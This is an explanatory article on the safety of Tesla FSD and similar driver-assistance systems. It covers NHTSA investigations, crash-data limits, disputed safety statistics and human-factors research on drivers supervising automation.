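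*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) disputes the claim that open-loop tests are meaningless. It blames the choice of test scenes and measures, and notes that the tests are efficient enough to speed up development. This seems right but incomplete. A recording with many children stepping into the road would expose the blind planner at once, but it would not show whether a network can recover from its own drift.

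Developers need closed-loop tests, in which the network's steering and braking determine the next image. These can take place in a simulator, on a track or on the road. A copycat network that never sets off from a red light fails these tests immediately. But a simulator's images may differ from real ones, and its simulated drivers may not react as people do, so a planner can pass in simulation and fail outside it.

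A carmaker can also check the planner while the car is driving. Separate software could detect signals and lane markings, and warn or brake if the planned path crosses a stop line on red. In effect, this brings back a written rule as a safeguard. The software catches only the violations that engineers have thought of, and it needs very good perception. If the planner runs one red light in 100,000 and the checker misreads one green light in 10,000 as red, there will be roughly ten false alarms for each real one.

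### Red lights and oncoming lanes

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by cars running FSD, covering an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas. The opening document from NHTSA (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and nobody killed. Most incidents fall into three groups, which overlap because some reports describe more than one violation.

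| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering on red, not stopping fully or misreading the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering oncoming lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In all six crash reports in the first row, the car entered the intersection on red and collided with other vehicles. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so the agency thought the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the issue at that intersection, but it is unclear whether it corrected a general weakness or only a local one, such as an error in the map.

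By December 2025 the number of reports had grown to 80. In a letter to Tesla that month, NHTSA (2025) also included violations at railway crossings in its definition of the alleged defect.

The agency's main concern is whether FSD acts too unexpectedly for the driver to supervise it. When the car is waiting at a red light, the driver has good reason to expect it to keep waiting. If the car then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and the crossing lane starts 5 metres ahead, it reaches the lane in 2.2 seconds. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds can still stop the car in time. If the driver looks at a phone for a second before starting to respond, the car will already be in the path of crossing traffic.

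Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. That month, 8,313 records still needed manual review because a search for words describing traffic violations had returned so much unrelated material, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla also expected to process only ten incidents a week for the detailed answers. NHTSA (2026) later gave it until 13 April to describe its software changes and until 17 April to submit the last of the crash timelines.

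The case appears to still be a preliminary evaluation. By early December 2026, nearly 14 months after it opened and well past the agency's eight-month target, there had been no news of an upgrade, a recall or a closure. In October, NHTSA (2026) opened a review of a related petition that alleges speeding in school zones, but that petition concerns Tesla's robotaxis.

### Did the car miss the light or ignore it?

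Tesla needs better perception if FSD missed the light, but better cameras would not help if FSD detected the light and drove on. For every incident with a crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should include how the software classified the signals, signs and markings, whether the classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the software planned to do. For a car that entered on red, this record would narrow down what went wrong.

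| Signal in the record | Planned action | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Green, or no signal | Go | Perception |
| Red, but assigned to another lane | Go | Matching signals to lanes, possibly through a map error |
| Red for the car's own lane | Go | Planning |
| Red for the car's own lane | Stop | Control software, or the driver pressed the accelerator |

With an end-to-end network, the third row is less certain than it looks. The record may show "red" because one output of the network classified the light as red, while the layers that produced the path used other information, such as the cars in the next lane. Engineers could test this by replaying the recording with only the colour of the light changed. If the planned path stays the same, the light did not determine it.

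None of these timelines is public, and the summaries support only guesses about what failed. Some owners reported that the screen showed the wrong signal, which suggests a perception failure. A car that stops and then enters the intersection on red may have detected the red light and gone anyway, or it may have misread the light a few seconds later. NHTSA was able to be more definite about the poor-visibility crashes, in which perception had failed.

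Some other crashes are as hard to interpret as the red-light ones. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on, but that doesn't show whether the software detected the sign. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two Teslas that stopped on freeways in October 2025 and were hit from behind. The cars may have stopped because of phantom braking, or by design because the driver had become unresponsive. Tesla blacked out the narrative and the software version in its public reports of those crashes.

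### Version 15 and the 25-fold claim

On 21 November 2026 Tesla began sending version 15 to a first group of customers. In the release notes, which Teslarati reproduces, Tesla wrote that a new vision encoder improved "the critical intervention rate by 25x". Tesla trained this encoder, which interprets the camera images, on millions of internet videos. In its announcement, Tesla instead described "25x better handling of safety critical cases", and Phil Duan, who helps lead its self-driving work, wrote that version 15 is 25 times safer than version 14 across the fleet, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*.

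Those are three different claims. A critical intervention is presumably a driver taking over to prevent something dangerous, but Tesla has not defined it. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla also does not give the starting figure or the driving conditions. Because Tesla published the number on the day the rollout began, it must come from earlier testing, not from ordinary customers' driving.

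*Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports Electrek's estimate that the claim would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which implies about 2,000 miles for the earlier version. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year on FSD would go from six critical interventions a year to one every four years, and would surely notice. But Duan wrote that the difference shows up only over millions of miles. Either Tesla counts much rarer events than Electrek assumed, or Duan was referring to crashes.

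The claim would be bold if it did refer to crashes. Tesla's October safety report, which predates version 15, gives about 6 million miles per major collision with FSD on. Twenty-five times that is 150 million miles. To show such a rate with 95% confidence, Tesla would need to log about 450 million miles on version 15 without a major collision.

Interventions are more frequent, so measuring a change in them takes far less driving. If Electrek's estimate is right, a million miles would produce about 20 critical interventions. Allowing for chance, that count would fit an improvement of anywhere from 16-fold to 41-fold, if the 2,000-mile figure is exact. That would be enough to confirm a large improvement, provided both versions drove on similar roads in similar weather. The first customers may not be typical, and fleet trackers at first logged the update only on Model Ys with Tesla's newer computer.

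A harder problem is that the number of interventions depends on the driver as well as the software. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old version makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and drivers catch 90 of them. The new version makes 50, but drivers trust it more and catch only 25. Interventions fall from 90 to 25, but uncaught errors rise from 10 to 25. This is a practical concern because version 15 also monitors drivers less strictly in its faster driving profiles.

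An outsider would therefore need Tesla's definition of a critical intervention, the counts and miles for both versions by road type and hardware, and some measure of the errors that drivers missed. Tesla could measure those errors by reviewing a random sample of drives in which nobody intervened. Some usable mileage data may already exist, because NHTSA asked for monthly miles with FSD engaged up to November 2025. That period ends a year before version 15, so the data could help only with the baseline.

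## What can crash reports and investigations establish?

Nobody outside Tesla can check its count of critical interventions. A company has less control over the evidence from a crash, because police interview the driver, the car's computers may save data and the manufacturer may have to report to NHTSA. When a crash involves partial automation, investigators need to find out whether the system was on, whether the driver had overridden it, what the software detected and where the driver was looking. Most kinds of evidence can establish only one or two of these points.

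| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's statement | What the driver remembers, or wants others to believe | Poor memory and self-interest |
| Police report | Positions, damage, witnesses, signs of alcohol | Police often can't read the car's automation data |
| Entry under the Standing General Order (SGO) | That the manufacturer reported the system as on shortly before the crash | Little about the cause, and many crashes may be missing |
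| Vehicle log | Speed, pedals, steering and sometimes detections | Contains only what the maker chose or had to record |
| Full investigation | How driver, car and road combined to produce the crash | Covers very few crashes and can take years |
| Trial record | Sworn testimony and internal company documents | Each side selects what it presents |

The order runs roughly from weakest to strongest, although a trial can bring out documents that crash investigators never saw.

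### What the driver says and what the car recorded

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the brick wall of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that a driver assistance system was on. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026), Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, soon replied on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

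NTSB's preliminary report *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) found that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (FSD) and then overridden it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

According to the criminal complaint described in Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home*, investigators combined the car's data with its camera footage, the driver's phone and his medical records. They found that he held the accelerator fully down for about six seconds and never touched the brake in the final minute, and they found no stuck pedal or other mechanical fault. He told investigators that his last memory was of driving on a highway, but he told paramedics that he had been changing the music and told medical staff that he had passed out. Hospital tests found no evidence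 of a seizure, stroke or heart attack.

Pedal data can't show whether a driver pressed the accelerator to go faster or mistook it for the brake. NHTSA considered such a mistake likely when it denied a petition to recall 2.2 million Teslas over sudden acceleration, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*. In Katy, prosecutors argue that the driver acted recklessly, and they cite searches on his phone about FSD being too timid. No court has tested that argument yet.

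It is also less clear who was steering. The headline of Condon's *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (2026) says a human was at the wheel, but the NTSB's preliminary report mentions only the accelerator. According to the complaint, pressing the accelerator gives the driver control of the speed while FSD keeps steering. The complaint also says that FSD started a left turn and that the wheel then straightened as the car accelerated. The driver may have straightened the wheel, or the software may have abandoned the turn. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

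In the second case, the only public evidence that FSD was on is still the driver's statement. Police had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, with cones and flares. Late on 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered the closed section at freeway speed and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. If his account is right, FSD drove the car through a marked closure, and the driver monitoring failed to keep him awake or stop the car.

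Digital Trends reports that investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was on. Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026) notes that the police also had not said whether the car had logged any alerts or whether the driver had responded to them. By early December they had published nothing from the car's logs. The driver's admission of being asleep is damaging, so that part of the statement is more believable. But a sleeping driver can't know whether the system stayed on until the impact.

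Drivers and witnesses also make honest mistakes. The Ford driver in Philadelphia estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph, but the car had recorded 72 mph. In San Antonio, neither the Ford driver nor a witness who had just avoided the stopped Honda remembered seeing flashing hazard lights. The NTSB found from police video and the Honda's bulb filaments that at least some of its hazard, tail or brake lights were probably on.

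### What the Standing General Order collects

Under the SGO, a manufacturer must report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and at least one of the following applies:

- someone died
- someone went to hospital
- the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle needed towing

The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out crashes in which the system switched off, or the driver took over, just before impact. A car at 70 mph covers about 940 metres in that time, so the database also includes crashes in which the driver had been in full control for many seconds. It includes crashes in which another car ran into the assisted one as well. An entry therefore shows that the system was on at or shortly before the crash, but not that it contributed.

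NHTSA changed its crash-reporting deadlines in June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital visit or a crash with a vulnerable road user, and five days to report the rest. They now have five days for everything. The five days begin only when the company learns of the crash, so no deadline applies to a crash it never hears about.

Crash reports can take months to appear. On 31 May 2026, a Model 3 hit the underside of an overturned truck on Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida, killing three people. Tesla reported the crash as a five-day notice, but it appeared among the September filings, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*, which relays Electrek's reporting. Tesla may have learned of the crash late or filed late, or publication may have been delayed.

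The entry gives the system's status as "Verified Engaged" and a speed of 71 mph, which may have been recorded some time before the impact. An overturned truck is an unusual shape, like the crossing trailers that Tesla's software failed to handle in Williston and Delray Beach, but the public part of the entry doesn't show whether the software detected the truck. Tesla withholds the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area as confidential business information. It does so in 99.9% of its reports, according to Electrek. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether Autopilot or FSD was in use.

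Electrek has been matching these entries to fatal crashes that news outlets covered as ordinary accidents. By mid-November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) had reported three more matches in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. An earlier match was a Model 3 that crashed at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, in May 2026, killing its driver. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* notes that no police statement or news report had mentioned driver assistance.

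The public account has a gap here, but the Katy crash is a reason not to assume an explanation too quickly. If a driver floored the accelerator with FSD on, the entry would presumably also be marked "Verified Engaged", and a speed of 104 mph is a reason to check the pedal data.

### How crashes go missing

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked for details. Ford had no automatic way of knowing that its system had been on in either crash.

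Ford's cars send telematics data over the mobile network, but the data do not include whether an airbag deployed, because Ford did not design the telematics programme to find reportable crashes. The cars also have a feature that calls emergency services after a crash. It made no call after the San Antonio crash, probably because nobody had switched it on. It did call after the Philadelphia crash, but the information it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was active.

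Ford filed 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. Drivers or their representatives were the source for 16, and the source for another 11 is unknown. Telematics is listed as the source for two, but one of those involved a test of a system still in development, and in the other, according to its description, the driver had reported the crash.

Tesla filed 2,439 reports in the same period, about 85% of the total, and no other carmaker filed more than 99. Telematics was the source for 83% of Tesla's reports. Level 2 systems are also common in other makes, since more than half of the 2023 models from nine other large carmakers had lane centring. The NTSB concludes that the database probably does not reflect the full extent of crashes with these systems.

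Some of the disparity may reflect real differences in safety, and some may reflect use, since Electrek believes that Tesla owners drive more miles with assistance on than anyone else. But differences in how many of their crashes makers learn about could produce a large gap on their own. If two makers each have 100 reportable crashes, and one learns of 90 while the other learns of 9, the first will report ten times as many.

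Tesla acknowledged to NHTSA in the visibility investigation that its reporting also has gaps. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that meets the SGO's criteria.

### What the car has to record

Nearly every new car in the US has an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar data from just before a crash. In December 2024, NHTSA changed the federal rules on what these recorders must store. It extended the required period from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the frequency from 2 to 10 readings a second, so a recorder will keep about 200 readings of each quantity instead of 10. At 70 mph, a car travels about 630 metres in 20 seconds, compared with 160 metres in 5.

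The longer record will help show when a driver braked or steered. The federal rule does not require it to show whether partial automation was on, what the system detected or whether it warned the driver. Carmakers record such data voluntarily, in other modules and in their own formats.

In the Ford crash in San Antonio, the module that stores BlueCruise data saved nothing. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police footage showed its hazard lights flashing after the crash, and the NTSB could not determine why the data was missing. No other module recorded collision warnings, so there was no direct record of whether the driver had received one. A separate stream of telematic data on BlueCruise stopped five and a half minutes before the impact. In the Ford crash in Philadelphia, the module worked but kept only two seconds of data. Investigators needed Ford's help to read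 it, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. Without that help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on.

The NTSB first asked for standard data on vehicle automation in 2017. In 2024, NHTSA planned a first step towards a rule requiring such data, but it dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union has required recorders to store the state of a car's safety and accident-avoidance systems in new models since July 2022 and in all new passenger cars since July 2024. The NTSB notes that this in effect also captures Level 2 operation. In its 2026 report, it recommends that US recorders store whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts the driver received and any faults.

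### Why a count is not a rate

The Dawn Project (2026), a group that campaigns against Tesla's software, told Congress in April that Tesla's self-driving technology had been involved in 3,069 crashes and 59 deaths since 2021. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, also spoke of deaths that the software "causes". The count supports the claim that the technology was involved but doesn't establish that it caused the deaths, for the same reasons that limit any single entry. The count also doesn't show whether the cars are more dangerous than others, because it doesn't account for how far they drove. Tesla's 264 reports for September 2026 were the highest monthly figure in Electrek's data, but if drivers use the system for twice as many miles, reports will double even if the risk per mile stays the same.

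Tesla publishes miles per crash, and its October safety report gives 6 million miles per major collision with FSD on. TechSpot puts human drivers in the US at one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or an estimated one per 200,000 miles if unreported crashes are included. On these numbers, FSD looks 12 or 30 times as safe as human drivers.

This comparison is unfair in several ways. Most police-reported crashes are not major collisions. Highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and drivers may use assistance mostly on highways. Middle-aged drivers crash less often than the youngest and oldest. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, has adjusted Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures for road type and driver age. The example below takes the same approach, using hypothetical numbers except for the 6 million and the 500,000.

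| Comparison with human drivers | Human miles per crash | FSD's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 12 times |
| Major collisions only, assuming one in five is major | 2.5 million | 2.4 times |
| The same mix of roads as FSD | 4.2 million | 1.4 times |
| The same ages of driver as well | 5.6 million | 1.1 times |

The third row uses human rates of 0.16 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.48 on other roads. Human drivers drive a quarter of their miles on highways, so their average is 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.75 × 0.48 = 0.40. If three-quarters of FSD miles are on highways, the comparable human rate is 0.75 × 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.24, or one collision per 4.2 million miles. The last row assumes that drivers of the same ages as Tesla drivers have 25% fewer crashes than average.

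Other assumptions could leave a larger advantage or turn it into a disadvantage. The baseline also includes old cars without automatic emergency braking, and the FSD figure measures the software together with the driver who corrects it. Senator Markey's office published a letter to NHTSA that questions Tesla's claim of "85% less crashes", which rests on a revised method. A reduction of 85% means about 6.7 times as many miles per crash. The corrections in the example shrink the advantage by a factor of 11, so a poor choice of baseline could account for a 6.7-fold difference.

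### Similar cars with and without partial automation

Comparing similar cars avoids many of these problems. Cicchino (2024), in a study for IIHS that the NTSB summarises, examined crash rates for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The study compared cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning. It controlled for factors including headlight ratings and visibility. Cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates, and IIHS concluded that these systems work mainly as convenience features.

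The study compares cars with and without the system, regardless of whether it was on. If drivers used it for 10% of their miles and it halved their crashes on those miles, total crashes would fall by only 5%. A change that small is hard to detect, whether it is a benefit or a harm. Automatic emergency braking is on almost all the time, which may partly explain why studies have found clear benefits from it. People who choose a car with partial automation may also drive differently from those who don't.

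The result is good evidence against a large overall benefit from these early systems. It is much weaker evidence about BlueCruise or FSD, which can do more and may encourage drivers to use them for more of their trips. It still weakens the assumption that a car must be safer because it steers itself, and companies that claim a benefit should have to show it.

### Cause, defect and fault

Three authorities are now investigating the Katy crash, with different aims. The NTSB is looking for the probable cause, NHTSA has opened a special crash investigation, and Harris County has charged the driver with manslaughter.

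The NTSB's probable cause can include both a driver's failure and a weakness in the car, as it did in the San Antonio crash. It does not establish who must pay, and US law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages.

A safety defect concerns a whole group of vehicles. NHTSA can find one even when drivers have behaved badly, if the design makes foreseeable misuse too easy. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's safeguards against misuse. Digital Trends notes that Tesla did not accept NHTSA's reasoning, so a recall does not mean that the company admits fault.

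Courts decide liability and can divide it between the driver and the manufacturer. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury in August 2025 found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash with Autopilot on, and the driver responsible for the rest. Tesla had to pay about $243 million, a large amount for a one-third share because $200 million of it was punitive damages, which punish a defendant's conduct. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone while pressing the accelerator, as in Katy. The jury still held Tesla partly responsible, so a driver's override does not necessarily clear the manufacturer.

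An expert for the plaintiffs recovered a record of the crash from the Autopilot computer after Tesla had said it could not find the data. The Dawn Project, citing court records, says Tesla withheld the data from investigators and plaintiffs. Without the record, the jury would have had to rely on the accounts of the driver and Tesla, and would have known much less about what the software had registered before the impact. The verdict does not establish that Autopilot was defective in every car, and it does not bind juries in other cases.

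## Why do drivers fail to catch the system's errors?

Some drivers in crashes like the one in *Benavides* were careless, but research on automation suggests that careful people would also struggle to catch the system's errors, because they have to keep watching a machine that almost always works.

### Watching is harder than driving

The best-known version of this argument, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates cars that steer themselves and is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't.

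Limited human attention makes it hard for drivers to check the system. Bainbridge cites laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults and that an automatic alarm must do it. But someone must then notice when the alarm fails, just as a driver must notice when the assistance system fails without warning.

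The half-hour limit may not apply directly to driving, since a busy road gives people more to look at than a steady dial. But a supervising driver has to notice when the system fails to respond, and months can pass between such failures.

Taking over is also difficult because drivers have little time to assess the traffic. Bainbridge noted that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from a screen has to work out within seconds which lanes are free and how fast the traffic ahead is moving. Bainbridge also warned that manual skills fade without practice, but this is probably less of a problem for motorists, since most still do a lot of ordinary driving.

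In her speech *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy cites a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they monitored passively than when they controlled the airspace, especially in heavy traffic. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* also found that people in a driving simulator responded to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when the car was steering. Most acted proactively when they were driving themselves.

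In a later article that reuses Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch credits her with predicting problems that have since led to accidents and calls the ironies "still unresolved".

### Wandering minds and deliberate misuse

A driver whose mind wanders may be looking straight ahead while thinking about work, without choosing to and often without noticing. A driver who deliberately misuses the system, for example by reading a message, knows that the car requires supervision. Automation complacency can contribute to both. A driver who has seen the car slow for traffic hundreds of times monitors the system less, and may also come to think that reading a quick message is safe.

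Users of Autopilot and FSD describe unintended lapses in attention in interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*. One said that music or a phone call had sometimes made them forget to nudge the steering wheel, which the car required as a sign of attention.

For *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people with no experience of partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers learned the timing of the car's attention reminders. As the month went on, they responded to the reminders faster but also spent more time looking away and doing other things. Mueller and colleagues add that drivers tend to believe such activities are safer with the system on.

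A camera can detect a phone in a driver's hand, but Mueller and colleagues note that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

### What drivers do on real roads

For *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) filmed ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy interstate. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances were longer, and so was the longest total time they spent looking away in a cluster of glances. These unusually long glances are dangerous because a driver can look at the road most of the time and still miss a hazard during one five-second look at a screen.

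*Visual attention and steering wheel control* (Morando et al., 2021) studied 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. Immediately after the drivers switched Autopilot on, glances down and towards the centre screen rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. The drivers seem to have relaxed because they had handed over the steering. The change was too sudden to be explained by mental fatigue, which would build up over a drive.

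Drivers can also become less attentive over weeks of using a system. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) studied ten volunteers who were lent a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control and lane centring. At first the drivers were about as attentive with the system as without it. After a month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. With cruise control alone, disengagement was similar to or lower than in manual driving, which suggests that having to steer helps keep drivers engaged. Homendy uses the adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but avoids lane centring because, she says, "I will get distracted."

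A larger analysis by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, compared the original group with two new ones and found a less consistent pattern. The table, which uses figures from the preprint, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), shows how much of the time drivers on limited-access roads were handling a phone, the car's controls, food or other objects.

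| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers, the original group) | 12% | 17% | 6% | 19% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 13% | 10% | 7% | 25% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15% | 19% | 32% | 34% | 7.9 |

Distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled in groups A and B. But the later figures come from an hour or less of driving per group, and the rise in group A was not statistically significant on this combined measure. Almost all of the increase in group B came from activities such as eating and grooming, while use of phones and screens fell.

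Group C provides much more data, and its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They drove more on highways than the other groups. They also had later versions of the software, released after an update that made the automated steering cut out less often. Their training emphasised the system's benefits, whereas groups A and B heard more about its limits. Any of these differences could explain the result.

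None of the studies shows how many crashes the extra distraction causes. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* draws on 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off. It states that the safety effects are unknown without a quantitative reference for how drivers' glances change.

### Crashing with eyes on the road

Test-track experiments in Sweden came closer to measuring missed hazards. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports on 106 drivers, 76 of whom took part in the two experiments most relevant here. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses the responses of those 76 in detail.

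Participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that appeared to drive itself, while a safety driver controlled it from the back seat. They followed another car at up to 70 km/h for half an hour without any problems. The researchers had told them to supervise the car and intervene if necessary, for example if an object was in the lane. Then the car ahead swerved, revealing a balloon car or a garbage bag about 60 metres away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

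Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Many had visibly reacted to the object several seconds earlier, when it briefly came into view over a crest. None of the drivers who hit the object braked, and only about half tried to steer.

Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of the 21 drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to respond. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the system's ability to handle the situation, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Among drivers who steered, those with high trust typically steered later. Trust may not be the whole cause, because the researchers asked about it only after the event, and crashing could have changed drivers' answers.

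Requiring drivers to hold the wheel didn't help either. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel hit the object, as did 12 of the 46 who didn't have to. The object was straight ahead, so hands on the wheel might still help if a car suddenly steered the wrong way.

The results show that gaze direction is useful but incomplete evidence of attention. A monitoring camera that checked only whether the eyes were pointing forward would have found almost nothing wrong in the final two seconds. Gaze over the preceding half hour was more informative, as 70% of the drivers who later crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. An unusually fixed gaze at the centre of the road was also a warning sign, so a rule that more forward gaze is better would miss some drivers at risk.

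### Can a more reliable system be just as dangerous?

If drivers watch less as a system improves, they can cancel out some of the improvement. For a given type of error,

harm per mile = errors per mile × share that the driver misses × harm per missed error

The following numbers are invented.

| | Older system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| System errors | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |
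| Share that the driver misses | 1% | 10% |
| Missed errors | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |

The improved system makes a tenth as many errors, but the harm per mile stays the same. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would correct the older system about once a month and the improved one about once every ten months. That person would reasonably conclude that the car had become much safer.

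There is no good evidence that drivers' miss rates on public roads rise tenfold when a system becomes ten times as reliable. To measure this, researchers would need similar drivers to supervise systems with different known error rates for long enough to miss some errors. The existing evidence is indirect. In the Volvo trial, distraction roughly tripled in two groups as drivers gained experience. If the miss rate also tripled, a system with a tenth as many errors would still cause 70% less harm.

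The track experiment supports the idea that trust makes misses more likely, but it also suggests a limit to the paradox. If drivers already miss 28% of surprise obstacles, their miss rate can rise at most 3.6-fold before it reaches 100%, so a tenfold reduction in system errors would reduce harm even if drivers stopped watching altogether. Inattention could cancel the whole benefit only if drivers started out very good at catching errors. A partial loss is more plausible than a complete one, so carmakers should not assume that fewer system errors mean proportionally fewer crashes.

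Bainbridge considered it a mistake to add artificial errors to keep process plant operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. Adding such errors on a highway would also be dangerous.

### How much time does a driver have?

At 75 mph, a car covers about 34 metres every second and needs roughly 64 metres to stop under full braking on a dry road.

| Delay before braking | Distance covered during the delay | Total distance to stop |
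|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 34 metres | 98 metres |
| 3 seconds | 101 metres | 165 metres |
| 5 seconds | 168 metres | 232 metres |

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of takeover time, nearly all of them done in simulators. It defined takeover time as the delay between a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, and the driver braking, steering or pressing a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that the average across those studies' experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, with means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it reflects how long they chose to take more than how fast they could act.

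Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and after a sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

In the newer review, Liang and colleagues also report 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, in which drivers took only 1.14 seconds on average. These were probably trained test drivers who expected to intervene, so ordinary owners may be slower. Some drivers also take much longer than the average. In one of the experiments the review lists, young drivers on a phone call in medium traffic took 3.7 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of about one second, so some would have needed five seconds or more.

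These times mostly describe drivers who received a signal to act. In a silent failure, the driver first has to realise that the car won't respond. The Ford driver in San Antonio had a clear view of the stopped Honda for about 400 metres, far more than the 232 metres needed even after a five-second delay. He was looking at the navigation screen for much of the approach, so slow reactions were not the main problem.

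In a crash in China, by contrast, the driver did react. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) at night on a highway in Anhui province, with driver assistance on. Roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic to the other side of the road. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow down only two to four seconds before it hit a concrete barrier. The driver took control about a second after the warning, then steered and braked. The last speed recorded before the impact was about 97 km/h (60 mph), and all three people in the car died.

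At 72 mph, a car travels 64 metres in two seconds and 129 metres in four. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes fully needs about 91 metres to stop. Braking alone therefore could not have prevented the crash if the warning came two seconds before impact. With four seconds' warning, a perfect emergency stop might have prevented it, but few people manage one just after taking over from an automated system.

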